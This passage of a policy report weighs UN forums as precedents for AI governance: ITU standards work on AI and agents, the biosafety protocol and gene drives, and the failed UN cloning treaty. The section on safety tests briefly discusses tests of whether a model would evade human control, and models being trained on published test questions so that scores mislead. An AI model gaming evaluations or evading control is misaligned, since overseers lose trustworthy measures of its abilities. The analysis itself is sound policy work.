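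The newspaper also pointed out that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy, partly because they lack the resources to write their own. These particular standards could have gained influence that way, but the general pattern is weak evidence that they did. By 2019, Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Those sales mostly came before the standards, and price, loans and political ties can explain them. Tenders or laws that cite the ITU texts would be better evidence of influence, but there is little public evidence that they exist. The standards may have made the products look more legitimate without changing who bought them.

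### The ITU's work on AI

The ITU has worked on AI since 2017. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development. An internal review in 2025 found over 100 separate AI activities.

The ITU's best-known AI activity is AI for Good, a yearly summit in Geneva with a programme of webinars, competitions and training. The July 2026 summit and a UN forum on the information society together drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). The summit mainly promotes useful applications, such as disaster warnings and advice for farmers, and attendance is weak evidence of its effect on risk.

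Work on a new subject often starts in a focus group, which non-members can join. Focus groups gather examples and draft reports, but they cannot approve standards and must pass their results to a study group. Current focus groups deal with AI-native phone networks and embodied AI, meaning systems such as robots that act in the physical world.

Much of the ITU's work on AI standards is close to its traditional business. Its study groups are writing standards for AI that balances the load on phone networks, predicts call quality or compresses images. The ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE have also set up a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications, which helps regulators find out what exists. The same partners have published two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes.

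The ITU's work closest to AI safety is on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One study group is drafting standards on security threats to agents, how to decide whether to trust an agent, and how an agent proves its identity. These problems require coordination because one company's systems have to recognise another company's agents. But here too, developers have started without the ITU. Anthropic released a protocol for connecting models to outside tools in 2024, and Google released one for communication between agents in 2025. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. An ITU standard could still spread as X.509 did, if those developers find a use for it.

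The report describes no standard for testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or whether it would evade human control. The closest items are a benchmarking framework for generative AI in telecommunications and a standard on methods for monitoring machine learning. This is partly because ITU's mandate is limited. The resolution governing this work, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), directs the agency to continue "within its mandate and core competencies" and limits it to AI related to telecommunications.

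### The plenipotentiary conference of 2026

Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) was one of two drafts that governments merged into that resolution. By 2026 the American position had changed. CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that in September President Trump announced that the United States would call AI "super intelligence" and dismissed international control of it as a "globalist scheme".

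A month later the United States proposed to rewrite the ITU resolution accordingly. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, the proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The five other proposals to amend the resolution came from Africa, Europe, Australia, the Arab states and a group of China, India and Vietnam. Rutkowski describes them as modest.

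The American government wanted to improve some of the ITU's work and was not trying to leave the organization or weaken everything it does. The first item in the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) is a new resolution to make the processing of satellite registrations more transparent, predictable and efficient. American companies run the largest satellite constellations and need other countries to respect their frequencies. These companies do not need the ITU in this way to release a language model, so the government can consistently want better spectrum management and no AI governance from the ITU.

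Some Asian governments wanted the ITU to go further. A common proposal for its 2025 development conference called for standards work to ensure "Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness". The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional body, lists the proposal on its page *New Res (AI)*. A Chinese delegate led the proposal, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. Even this proposal covered only AI in telecommunications.

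The plenipotentiary ended in Doha on 27 November 2026. Delegations from 179 states attended, and 158 signed the Final Acts. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that they reached consensus on priorities that include AI. They agreed to advance international standards for AI security and interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together. It is unclear from the public announcement whether any of the American amendments survived. The Final Acts would show this, but CircleID notes that the ITU restricted the provisional version to authorised users.

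The announced priority fits what the ITU already does. Security standards could reduce some risks, for example by making it harder for an attacker to impersonate a trusted agent, but they would not determine which models a company may release.

### Are safety tests a coordination problem?

A safety standard for frontier models would need at least a common test and a rule about what happens when a model fails it. Agreeing on a test is mostly a coordination problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer sells a model in ten countries and each requires its own $2 million safety test. A single test accepted by all ten would save the developer $18 million and let regulators compare results across companies. Developers would argue about whose method to use, but once they had settled on one, few would want to return to separate national tests.

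The rule about failure, by contrast, is a collaboration problem and needs somebody to check the results. Suppose the standard delays any model that completes more than 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks until its developer adds safeguards, and a new model completes 25%. If a two-month delay costs $500 million in sales, the developer has a strong reason to push for a higher limit, an easier way to pass or a test on which the model scores 15%. Its competitors have the same reason, even if a strict limit would make all of them safer. Passing a lax test does not immediately hurt a developer in the way that breaking a radio rule spoils the offender's own signal.

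Unlike radio frequencies, tests can become less useful once they are public. Developers can train a model on the published questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability. Detailed tests for biological weapons could also help people who want to make them. A useful standard might therefore have to publish its general method and keep the questions secret, which is difficult for an agency whose drafts circulate among 194 states.

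Developers, specialist evaluators and government institutes write most AI safety tests today. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, but there was no common level. Independent groups such as METR design tests of how long and complex a task an AI agent can complete. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release and has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Many American evaluators have adopted Inspect without any treaty or UN Recommendation, much as universities adopted the internet protocols.

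Formal standards bodies have focused more on how organisations manage AI than on measuring how dangerous it is. ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI systems in 2023, and a company can be certified under it without its models passing any particular test for dangerous abilities. The European Union has gone further with its 2025 code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models agree to assess specific dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is enforced with fines.

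In November 2024, nine governments and the European Union formed a network of AI institutes to compare testing methods. Its members have since run joint tests and found that small choices about language and settings can change a result, a kind of problem that common standards can fix. The network is small and its members have technical staff who work with the models, so it resembles the team behind H.264 more than a UN conference. But China was not a founding member. China and the United States both belong to the ITU, which could help spread an agreed testing method to countries that have no institute, but somebody else would first have to write a method that both countries accept.

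## Genetically modified organisms and gene drives under the biodiversity convention

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) became the UN's main forum for genetically modified organisms. Many governments wanted to keep these organisms out, or at least examine them first, whereas most ITU standards deal with technology that companies and governments want to spread. The treaty opened for signature in 1992 and has 196 parties. It aims to conserve nature, keep its use sustainable and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. The United States signed it in 1993, but the Senate has never approved it.

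Companies began to sell genetically modified seed on a large scale in 1996, the year negotiations on a biosafety protocol to the CBD started. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed in February 1999, mainly because six exporting countries rejected the proposed rules for farm commodities. The six, known as the Miami Group, were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. Governments adopted a compromise, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in January 2000. It entered into force in September 2003 and now has more than 170 parties.

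### How an importing state gives or refuses consent

The protocol covers living modified organisms, which include seeds, live fish and microbes but not flour or oil from a modified crop. Its central procedure, advance informed agreement, applies before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment.

1. The exporter or its government notifies the importing state in writing. The notice describes the organism, the modification and the intended use, and includes a risk assessment.
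2. The importing state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and say whether it will follow its own law or the protocol's procedure.
3. Assessors identify traits that could harm biodiversity, estimate how likely and how serious each harm would be, and judge whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. The importing state can require the exporter to do this work and pay for it.
4. Within 270 days of the notice, the importing state approves the shipment, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions.
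5. The importing state can change its decision when new evidence appears, and the exporter can ask for a review.

Silence never counts as consent. An importing state may also refuse when the science is uncertain, although it still needs a risk assessment.

The Miami Group obtained an exception from advance informed agreement for maize, soybeans and other crops intended for food, animal feed or processing, which make up most of the trade in modified organisms. A government that approves such a crop at home only has to post the decision on a shared website within 15 days. Importing states then rely on their own laws.

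Advance informed agreement works without international inspectors because the importing state bears the risk and also controls its own ports. It can refuse a cargo without relying on the exporter's government to restrain anyone. The restraint agreements discussed earlier lack this advantage because each state depends on what the other does at home.

### Exporters outside the protocol

Of the six Miami Group countries, only Uruguay has clearly joined the protocol. The United States cannot join without first joining the CBD, Argentina and Canada signed but never ratified, and Australia did not sign. Other governments had weakened the protocol to satisfy these exporters, most of which then stayed out. In 2019 the United States, Argentina and Canada grew about 57% of the world's modified crops by area, according to ISAAA, an industry-supported group, though Brazil, the second-largest grower,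 did join.

Non-members still have to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. In 2011 the Swiss company Syngenta began selling American farmers a modified maize that China had not approved. China started rejecting American cargoes that contained it in late 2013, and Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims from American farmers and grain businesses. The rejections had this effect because of China's market power, and China's approval rules were older than its membership of the protocol.

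Staying out did help the exporters in trade disputes. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the European Union had stopped approving genetically modified products. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been a general freeze on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, and undue delay for 24 of the 27 products at issue. It also found that six member states had banned products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the products were safe or whether the EU could require approval.

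The EU had argued that the panel should read trade law in the light of the Cartagena Protocol. The panel answered that it only had to consider treaties that bound every WTO member, and the United States was not a party to the protocol. International lawyers criticised this reading because hardly any environmental treaty could pass this test. The protocol itself did not settle how it relates to trade law, since its preamble states both that it does not change rights under existing agreements and that it is not subordinate to them.

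Even so, the ruling did not bring modified crops to most European fields. The EU resumed import approvals, but since 2015 its members have been able to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half have done so. In Mexico, too, trade law did more to protect sales of modified crops than to persuade the government to allow their cultivation. In December 2024 a panel under the North American trade agreement ruled against Mexico's restrictions on modified maize in dough and tortillas, again for lack of a proper risk assessment. Mexico dropped the restrictions, then amended its constitution to ban planting modified maize.

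### Did the protocol build capacity or delay crops?

In 2000 most developing countries had no office that could assess a modified organism. The UN Environment Programme, with money from the Global Environment Facility, helped more than 120 countries draft biosafety laws and procedures. *The Influence of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Gupta and Falkner, 2006) compared Mexico, China and South Africa and concluded that the protocol had made biosafety more important in domestic policy, though the three countries' policies still differed.

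Countries found it easier to write biosafety laws than to pay for people to apply them. A study for the United Nations University, *Internationally Funded Training in Biotechnology and Biosafety* (Johnston and colleagues, 2008), found very wide gaps in the staff, laboratories and money that countries needed to run their new systems.

Paarlberg (2008) is more critical, arguing in *Starved for Science* that UN training, European aid and campaign groups led African governments to copy Europe's cautious rules, even though African farmers had far more to gain from better crops than European consumers did. *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler et al., 2017) estimates that postponing an insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria by one year would cost $33 million to $46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths.

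Those estimates depend on how quickly farmers would have taken up the seed, and they count the losses from delay whatever its cause. Much of the delay had causes other than the protocol. Kenya already had a biosafety law and a regulator by 2012, when its cabinet banned imports of modified food after a French feeding study in rats. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban lasted until 2022. Brazil and South Africa planted modified crops on a large scale while they were parties to the protocol.

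A regulator can also make approval possible. Nigeria passed its biosafety law in 2015 and approved a genetically modified cowpea in 2019. The protocol seems to have given many countries a legal route to a decision, though a slow one in some, and it had less effect on what they decided.

### Why gene drives do not fit the procedure

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, usually because it copies itself onto the matching chromosome. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

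In a simplified calculation, a gene drive that starts in 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population spreads to more than 99% of them in nine generations, while an ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 1%. The calculation assumes that the drive always copies itself and has no effect on survival, and that the mosquitoes mate at random. A mosquito then passes on the normal version of the gene only if it inherited that version from both parents, so the normal share is squared each generation. It falls from 0.99 to 0.99², or about 98%, in the first generation and to 0.99⁵¹², or less than 1%, in the ninth.

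In September 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive that makes females sterile had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so such a drive could save many lives. But nobody knows how well it would work in the wild, how losing a mosquito species would affect ecosystems there, or whether anyone could reverse it.

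Advance informed agreement relies on an exporter sending a shipment through a border post, so it doesn't cover a modified mosquito that flies into the next country. For unintentional movements, the protocol requires a state only to notify and consult neighbours that a release may affect, and they have no veto. AI systems raise the same difficulty. A government can license an AI product that a foreign company wants to sell to its hospitals, much as it licenses seed, but licensing gives it no control over a cyberattack that somebody abroad carries out with a model never sold in its territory.

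### From calls for a moratorium to the 2018 decision

In 2010 the CBD's parties first invited information on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems (EBSA, *Keeping pace with synthetic biology*, 2026). By 2014 many delegates had instructions to seek a complete moratorium on releasing synthetically modified organisms. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and Britain led the opposition, according to the campaign organisation ETC Group. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they decide by consensus, and in 2014 they only urged one another to take a precautionary approach. In 2016 they noted that this approach could also apply to some organisms with gene drives (decision reproduced in InforMEA, *Synthetic biology*).

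Decision 14/19, of November 2018, is the most specific. It calls on governments to consider releasing gene drives, even in experiments, only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to manage the risk. According to CBD Alliance's *Target 17* (2022), a newsletter by campaign groups, it also calls for the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that a release might affect. But consent need only be "sought or obtained", and only where appropriate and in accordance with national law. A government that sought consent and went ahead without getting it could claim to have complied.

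Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild since then, but this is weak evidence of restraint because no drive was ready for release. Where a government has intervened, it has used its own powers. In August 2025, Burkina Faso stopped the work there of Target Malaria, a research project that develops gene drives, days after the project released modified mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive.

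Judging by the CBD's record on "terminator" seeds, the 2018 decision has a better chance of lasting influence. These seeds grow into plants whose own seed is sterile, so farmers must buy again. In 2000 the parties recommended that governments not approve field tests of the technology until better evidence was available. India and Brazil later restricted it by law, and no company has sold such seeds. But Monsanto had already promised in 1999 not to commercialise them, after farmers and aid organisations protested. The product had few defenders left by 2000, and the UN decision that year probably helped turn one company's promise into a wider norm.

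### The horizon-scanning process

In 2018 the parties also agreed on the need to look regularly for new developments in synthetic biology and assess them, a process they called horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment. According to the campaign group Third World Network, a few rich and developing countries tried to end the discussion in 2022, but others objected that the technology was moving fast. That December the parties set up the process for one two-year period, with an expert group to run it.

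The experts picked five priorities, including gene drives, vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, and the combination of synthetic biology with AI. At their next conference, in Cali in 2024, the parties merely "noted" this work. They did not mention the five priorities or explicitly continue the process. Instead they asked for a plan to help countries build their own capacity in synthetic biology, and for a new expert group with more emphasis on benefits. *COP16*, a report for Third World Network (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2024), called the decision "disappointingly hollow", though it noted that some assessment would continue.

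*The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Tsioumani and Rabitz, 2025) describes Cali as part of a longer retreat from binding rules. The parties concluded three binding protocols between 2000 and 2010 and have since produced voluntary guidance and vague decisions. The paper attributes this to changed interests. In the 1990s developing countries mostly expected to import biotechnology, and the EU wanted strict rules. Now Brazil, China and India have large biotechnology industries, some African countries hope to use gene drives against disease, and the EU has been considering looser rules for some gene-edited crops.

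Supporters of the technology think the convention has paid too much attention to harm. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025) takes this view, though it is a review by employees of the chemical and seed company BASF, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. Gene Drive Network's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) adds that many countries lack the means to find out what synthetic biology could do for them. That point is hard to dismiss, because a country without its own specialists can neither use the technology nor judge its risks. A capacity plan could help with both, but it is a poor substitute for horizon scanning, because training people in one country does not warn others about new developments.

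### The 2026 expert group and Yerevan

The new group met in Montreal for four days in May 2026. Two passages in the CBD's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026) illustrate how such groups work.

The secretariat had commissioned an independent study for the meeting, and the experts rejected it. They criticised its search terms, its small survey sample, how it excluded articles based on journal prestige and how it linked synthetic biology to the convention's targets. They concluded that it "lacked sufficient scientific rigour", though some of its findings matched earlier work. Eight civil society groups had separately complained that the organisations behind the study had conflicts of interest. Two months later, the Gene Drive Network's paper still cited the study in support of capacity-building.

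The group also ran out of time. It chose five priority areas from a list of 12 recent developments and put AI and computational biology first. It discussed AI, but the meeting closed at 9.45 on the Friday evening before it reached the other four areas, which included artificial cells and conservation uses. In its conclusions, the group still supported horizon scanning and a process to assess new developments.

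Governments discussed these conclusions in Nairobi that summer but did not settle the main disputes. In UN drafts, brackets mark text that has not been agreed. The draft in CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026) bracketed the choice between "Adopts" and "Takes note of" for the capacity plan, the word "voluntary", and the text on horizon scanning. A companion CBD draft bracketed the precautionary approach to releases, which the parties had agreed on several times since 2014. Draft text in a paper by the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity, IIFB (2026), provided for another expert group, whose results would reach governments before the 2028 conference.

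The Yerevan conference ended on 31 October 2026 with nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of living modified organisms. CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announced both without describing their content, so it does not show whether horizon scanning survived. Carbon Brief's detailed *COP17* (2026) has no section on synthetic biology among its key outcomes, where a moratorium or a new binding rule would almost certainly have appeared. Governments seem to have agreed on wording for what had become a minor item, at a conference where they argued mostly about money.

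### Expert groups as a precedent for the Panel

These groups are temporary committees of the treaty conference, unlike the separate intergovernmental panel that assesses the state of biodiversity. They are closer to the AI Panel in size and subject than in independence.

| | CBD expert groups | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Governments and observers nominate; the secretariat chooses, in consultation with officers of the scientific committee | Open call; the Secretary-General chooses and the Assembly appoints |
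| Questions | The treaty conference sets them for each group | A standing mandate to assess research on AI |
| Duration | Usually one period between conferences | Three-year terms; the Assembly may review the mandate from September 2027 |
| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose them and the secretariat assesses them | Members disclose them; the resolution names no one to assess them |
| Next step for findings | Governments negotiate a decision by consensus | The Panel presents its report to the Dialogue and the Assembly |

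Parties to the CBD supplied 16 of the 28 experts who attended in 2026. Observer organisations supplied eight, and the rest came from a non-party and from indigenous, women's and youth groups. Six members declared possible conflicts of interest. One worked for a biotechnology company, and another held an active patent on a gene drive. The secretariat decided that all six could take part. Excluding them might have left the group with less expertise, as excluding company employees might on the AI Panel, but a procedure that clears everyone does little to reassure critics. Third World Network has asked for the rules to cover consultants too, since the disputed study came from outside the group.

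Governments have used the experts' work when it helped them negotiate. Negotiators still use the definition of synthetic biology that an expert group proposed in 2015, though the 2026 experts complained that it leaves unclear which applications count. The same group concluded that the organisms synthetic biology was then producing were similar to the living modified organisms already covered by the Cartagena Protocol, so governments did not need a new treaty to regulate them.

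Governments tended to withhold approval from expert work they disliked and rarely tried to refute it. An expert group under the protocol spent much of 2008 to 2016 on general guidance for risk assessment. Several exporting countries thought the guidance too cautious, and the parties only took note of it. In 2024 the parties again only noted the work of the synthetic biology group, left its five priorities out of their decision and gave the next group different questions. Because the parties decide by consensus, a few states could block approval of findings that most others accepted.

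The Panel is better protected against this. Its report appears every year whether or not governments like it, and a few states could not block the renewal of the Panel's mandate, because the Assembly can vote. A majority could still narrow the Panel's questions at the Assembly's review, as the CBD's parties did in Cali. Governments can also ignore the Panel's findings without a negotiation, whereas in Nairobi they had to argue over the experts' conclusions before leaving any out.

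## Human cloning and heritable genome editing

The biodiversity convention covers modified crops and gene drives in wild species, but not changes to people. Governments took human cloning to the General Assembly instead. Nearly all of them wanted to ban the birth of cloned babies, yet they never agreed on a treaty.

To clone a mammal, scientists remove the nucleus of an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell. In reproductive cloning, they place the resulting embryo in a womb. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, they take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. They hope to grow tissue that a patient's immune system will not reject.

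In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, responded that November with the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997). Article 11 rules out practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings". UNESCO's members adopted the declaration unanimously and the General Assembly endorsed it a year later, but it is not binding.

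### The French and German proposal

In August 2001 the Italian embryologist Severino Antinori claimed to have 700 couples willing to take part in an attempt to create a cloned baby. That month France and Germany asked the UN to negotiate a binding convention against reproductive cloning. Both countries already prohibited research cloning, but they left it out of their proposal because governments disagreed about it. Fifty states co-sponsored the resolution that began the process in December 2001, and France and Germany wanted a draft treaty by the end of 2003.

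The United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2002), the report of a working group that met that September, records that all speakers firmly opposed reproductive cloning. But Spain argued that nobody could monitor a ban on reproductive cloning alone. Research cloning begins with the same steps, so a laboratory could legally make an embryo for research that somebody could then implant. Spain also thought a partial ban would look like tacit acceptance of research cloning.

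France and Germany replied that holding out for a complete ban would undermine the narrower ban they could get quickly. To reassure Spain and its allies, they proposed saying in the treaty's mandate that the ban did not authorise other forms of cloning, and allowing stricter national laws. They also offered talks on other forms of cloning as soon as the first treaty was finished. Other delegations suggested banning research cloning for up to five years, or adding rules on it that each state could accept or reject. None of these ideas produced agreement.

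### How the wider ban displaced the narrow one

The United States objected mainly on moral grounds, so better monitoring would not have satisfied it. A treaty that let laboratories create cloned embryos but forbade implanting them would in effect require laboratories to destroy them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Puts Off U.N. Ban on Cloning* quotes an American legal adviser who called this "a morally abhorrent prospect". Mantell (2002) quotes another American official as saying that "no decision is better than a bad decision".

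Supporters of research cloning were just as unwilling to accept a total ban. In simplified form, the two sides ranked the possible outcomes as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Costa Rica and allies | Ban on all cloning | No treaty | Ban on reproductive cloning only |
| Belgium, Britain and allies | Ban on reproductive cloning only | No treaty | Ban on all cloning |

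All the states agreed that reproductive cloning was wrong, but they disagreed about whether a treaty banning only that was better than no treaty. This disagreement hardly mattered until the United States and its allies insisted that the treaty also ban research cloning. Each side then preferred deadlock to the other's text.

Many governments' views were less settled than the table suggests, and American lobbying influenced some of them. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, supporters of the narrow treaty had hoped that the United States would object without blocking it. By the autumn of 2002 about 40 countries wanted the wider ban, enough to prevent consensus, and the United States persuaded the Assembly's legal committee to wait a year. Mantell reports that some observers suspected Washington wanted a deadlock because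 it would please both religious conservatives and American companies researching therapeutic cloning.

Positions hardened in 2003. Early that year the German parliament instructed its government to stop pursuing the narrow treaty. Costa Rica's draft resolution, which called for a treaty against all human cloning, had 45 sponsors, including the United States. A Belgian draft had 14, including Britain, China and Japan. According to the United Nations (2003) summary, the Belgian draft would have obliged states to ban reproductive cloning but let each state choose whether to control research cloning by a ban, a moratorium or legislation. The Center for Genetics and Society, which favours strict limits, also blames supporters of research cloning, saying they now wanted the treaty to endorse it, although the Belgian draft did not do so.

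The committee never voted on either draft. On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic countries, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings* records that the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. France, Germany and Belgium voted for it. In December the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year. Aschwanden's *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* reports that the United States and Costa Rica had wanted to force a vote on their treaty but apparently found they would lose.

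The cloning talks show that a forum can deadlock even when its rules don't require consensus. Unlike the parties to the CCW, the Assembly could have started treaty negotiations by a majority vote. But a treaty on Costa Rica's terms would probably not have bound Britain, China or Belgium, which allowed research cloning. No group of states took the narrow ban to another forum, as Canada had done with landmines.

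Widening a negotiation can also help if states can trade concessions on different subjects. A developing country might accept an AI safety standard in return for computing power and training. States could not make such a trade over research cloning, because each side saw it as a question of principle. The AI Dialogue covers seven themes, so the same problem could arise there in 2027 if governments agree on a specific danger but tie it to a dispute over free expression or open-source models.

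### The 2005 declaration

In November 2004 the committee gave up on a treaty and turned to a non-binding declaration, based on an Italian draft. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) reports that a Belgian attempt to replace the paragraph on cloning failed by 52 votes to 55, and that the committee then approved the declaration by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Seven more delegations later said they had meant to vote in favour, but even 91 votes would have been less than half of the 191 member states.

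The declaration calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning, but only "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and the protection of human life. A government that sees no conflict between research cloning and human dignity could read this as permission. Britain and China did not want to rely on that reading, so they voted against the declaration. Britain, Belgium, China and Japan announced that their policies would not change. Canada and Norway also voted against it, although both prohibited reproductive and research cloning at home. Norway saw no merit in a non-binding text, and Canada objected that the text strayed into reproductive rights.

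Every country opposed reproductive cloning, but the Assembly ended up with a weaker statement against it than the one it had endorsed in 1998. The 2005 declaration specifically mentions reproductive cloning only in its preamble, which quotes UNESCO's Article 11. Belgium had to propose the quotation as an amendment, and 47 countries voted against including it.

### UNESCO tries again

UNESCO reopened the question in 2008. For *The global governance of human cloning*, Langlois (2017) followed the debate by reading official records and attending the meetings. A working group of independent experts recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning that year, dropped the idea in 2009 and returned to it in 2010. The United States, Germany and Brazil preferred to leave things as they were. One expert asked why Germany and Brazil now thought a treaty premature when they had considered it timely in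 2001. In 2011 the group proposed leaving research cloning to national law, but by then the experts were divided too, and UNESCO dropped the subject.

Returning to the narrow scope was not enough to revive the agreement. Several governments expected the same quarrel as in New York, and no cloned baby had appeared to make the matter urgent. In 2015 the experts again called for a binding ban, and this time UNESCO's committee of governments called their recommendations "pertinent and timely", but no negotiations followed.

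The lack of a treaty has probably done little harm so far. Several people have claimed to have cloned a baby, but none has produced convincing evidence. Cloning often fails in animals and can endanger both mother and offspring, so even many people who don't object to human cloning in principle think it would be wrong to try it now.

### The edited babies and the WHO committee

Heritable genome editing is closer to practical use. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. UNESCO's 1997 declaration does not prohibit it, and Article 24 only calls for UNESCO's bioethics committee to examine practices that "could be contrary to human dignity, such as germ-line interventions".

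In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, set up an expert committee the following month. It reported in July 2021. GEN (2021) lists nine main recommendations:

- WHO should keep leading on the subject and at least repeat its director-general's 2019 statement against heritable editing.
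- It should work with others on oversight and hold more meetings.
- It should keep developing its registry of clinical trials.
- Research should take place only in countries with responsible policies and oversight.
- WHO should develop a way for people to report illegal or unsafe work.
- It should work with others on fair access to the technology, including patents.
- The UN should set up a working group on public dialogue and an ethical framework.
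- WHO should adopt ethical principles for its own use.
- It should review all these recommendations within three years.

WHO had already started the registry in 2019, and it listed 126 trials by the time of the report. According to Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021), the committee admitted that publicity would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists. He Jiankui had entered his own trial in a Chinese registry long after he began it.

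A reporting channel might have done more in his case, because several American scientists knew of his plans and did not alert the authorities. There is little public sign that WHO ever opened such a channel or published the review due in 2024. The UN working group does not seem to have been set up either. Most of the committee's recommendations were for WHO to do more work, which the committee could not fund or staff.

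WHO's clearest success came before the report. In 2019 the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. According to GEN, WHO's director-general called such experiments irresponsible, and the Russian authorities soon made clear that they would not allow them. This is good evidence of influence, though Russia had little to gain from letting him go ahead and might have refused anyway.

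### What China, scientists and companies did

Unlike WHO, China could impose criminal penalties. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China had no specific offence of editing babies, so it created one that took effect in March 2021, four months before WHO's committee reported. Anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can now face up to seven years in prison.

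Scientists also acted on their own. The organisers of the 2018 conference where He presented his work called the work irresponsible, and his university dismissed him. In 2020 a commission of American and British scientific academies concluded that nobody should use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy until researchers could edit embryos reliably. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. These statements are not legally binding, but they can still influence academic researchers, who depend on journals, grants and the good opinion of their colleagues.

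Private companies depend on these much less. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both said they would first study whether it was safe, and neither had reported a pregnancy by the end of the year. The United States has no criminal ban on heritable editing, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of it, a restriction Congress has to keep renewing.

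A company can also take its work abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The WHO committee had already considered a similar hypothetical case, in which a clinic offers embryo editing to foreign clients in a country with minimal oversight. American or Chinese law does little to stop such a clinic, and a treaty would help only if the host country joined and enforced it.

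### Did UN declarations lead to national bans?

National bans are now common, and UNESCO might claim some credit for them. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) examined the rules in 30 countries and found that 23 had national laws on cloning. All of these laws came before the UN declaration of 2005, so it cannot have caused them.

The case for the 1997 declaration is better. By the dates in the survey, about eight of the 23 countries had prohibited reproductive cloning before UNESCO adopted the declaration, some of them through older laws on embryos. Four more did so between 1998 and 2001, and eleven between 2002 and 2004, while the UN was debating a treaty. The UN debate may have prompted some governments to legislate. But Antinori's announcement and the cloning of Dolly had also alarmed national parliaments, and the survey does not show whether legislators relied on the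 UN texts.

The 2005 declaration did not hold back research cloning either. Australia voted for it and legalised research cloning the next year. Spain had led the campaign for a total ban in 2002, but after a change of government it voted against the declaration, and it allowed research cloning in 2007.

Bans on heritable editing are even more widespread. Françoise Baylis, a member of the WHO committee, and her colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Many of these bans are older than modern editing tools. In Europe, the more likely international influence is a treaty from outside the UN, the Council of Europe's 1997 biomedicine convention, which prohibits heritable changes and binds the states that ratify it.

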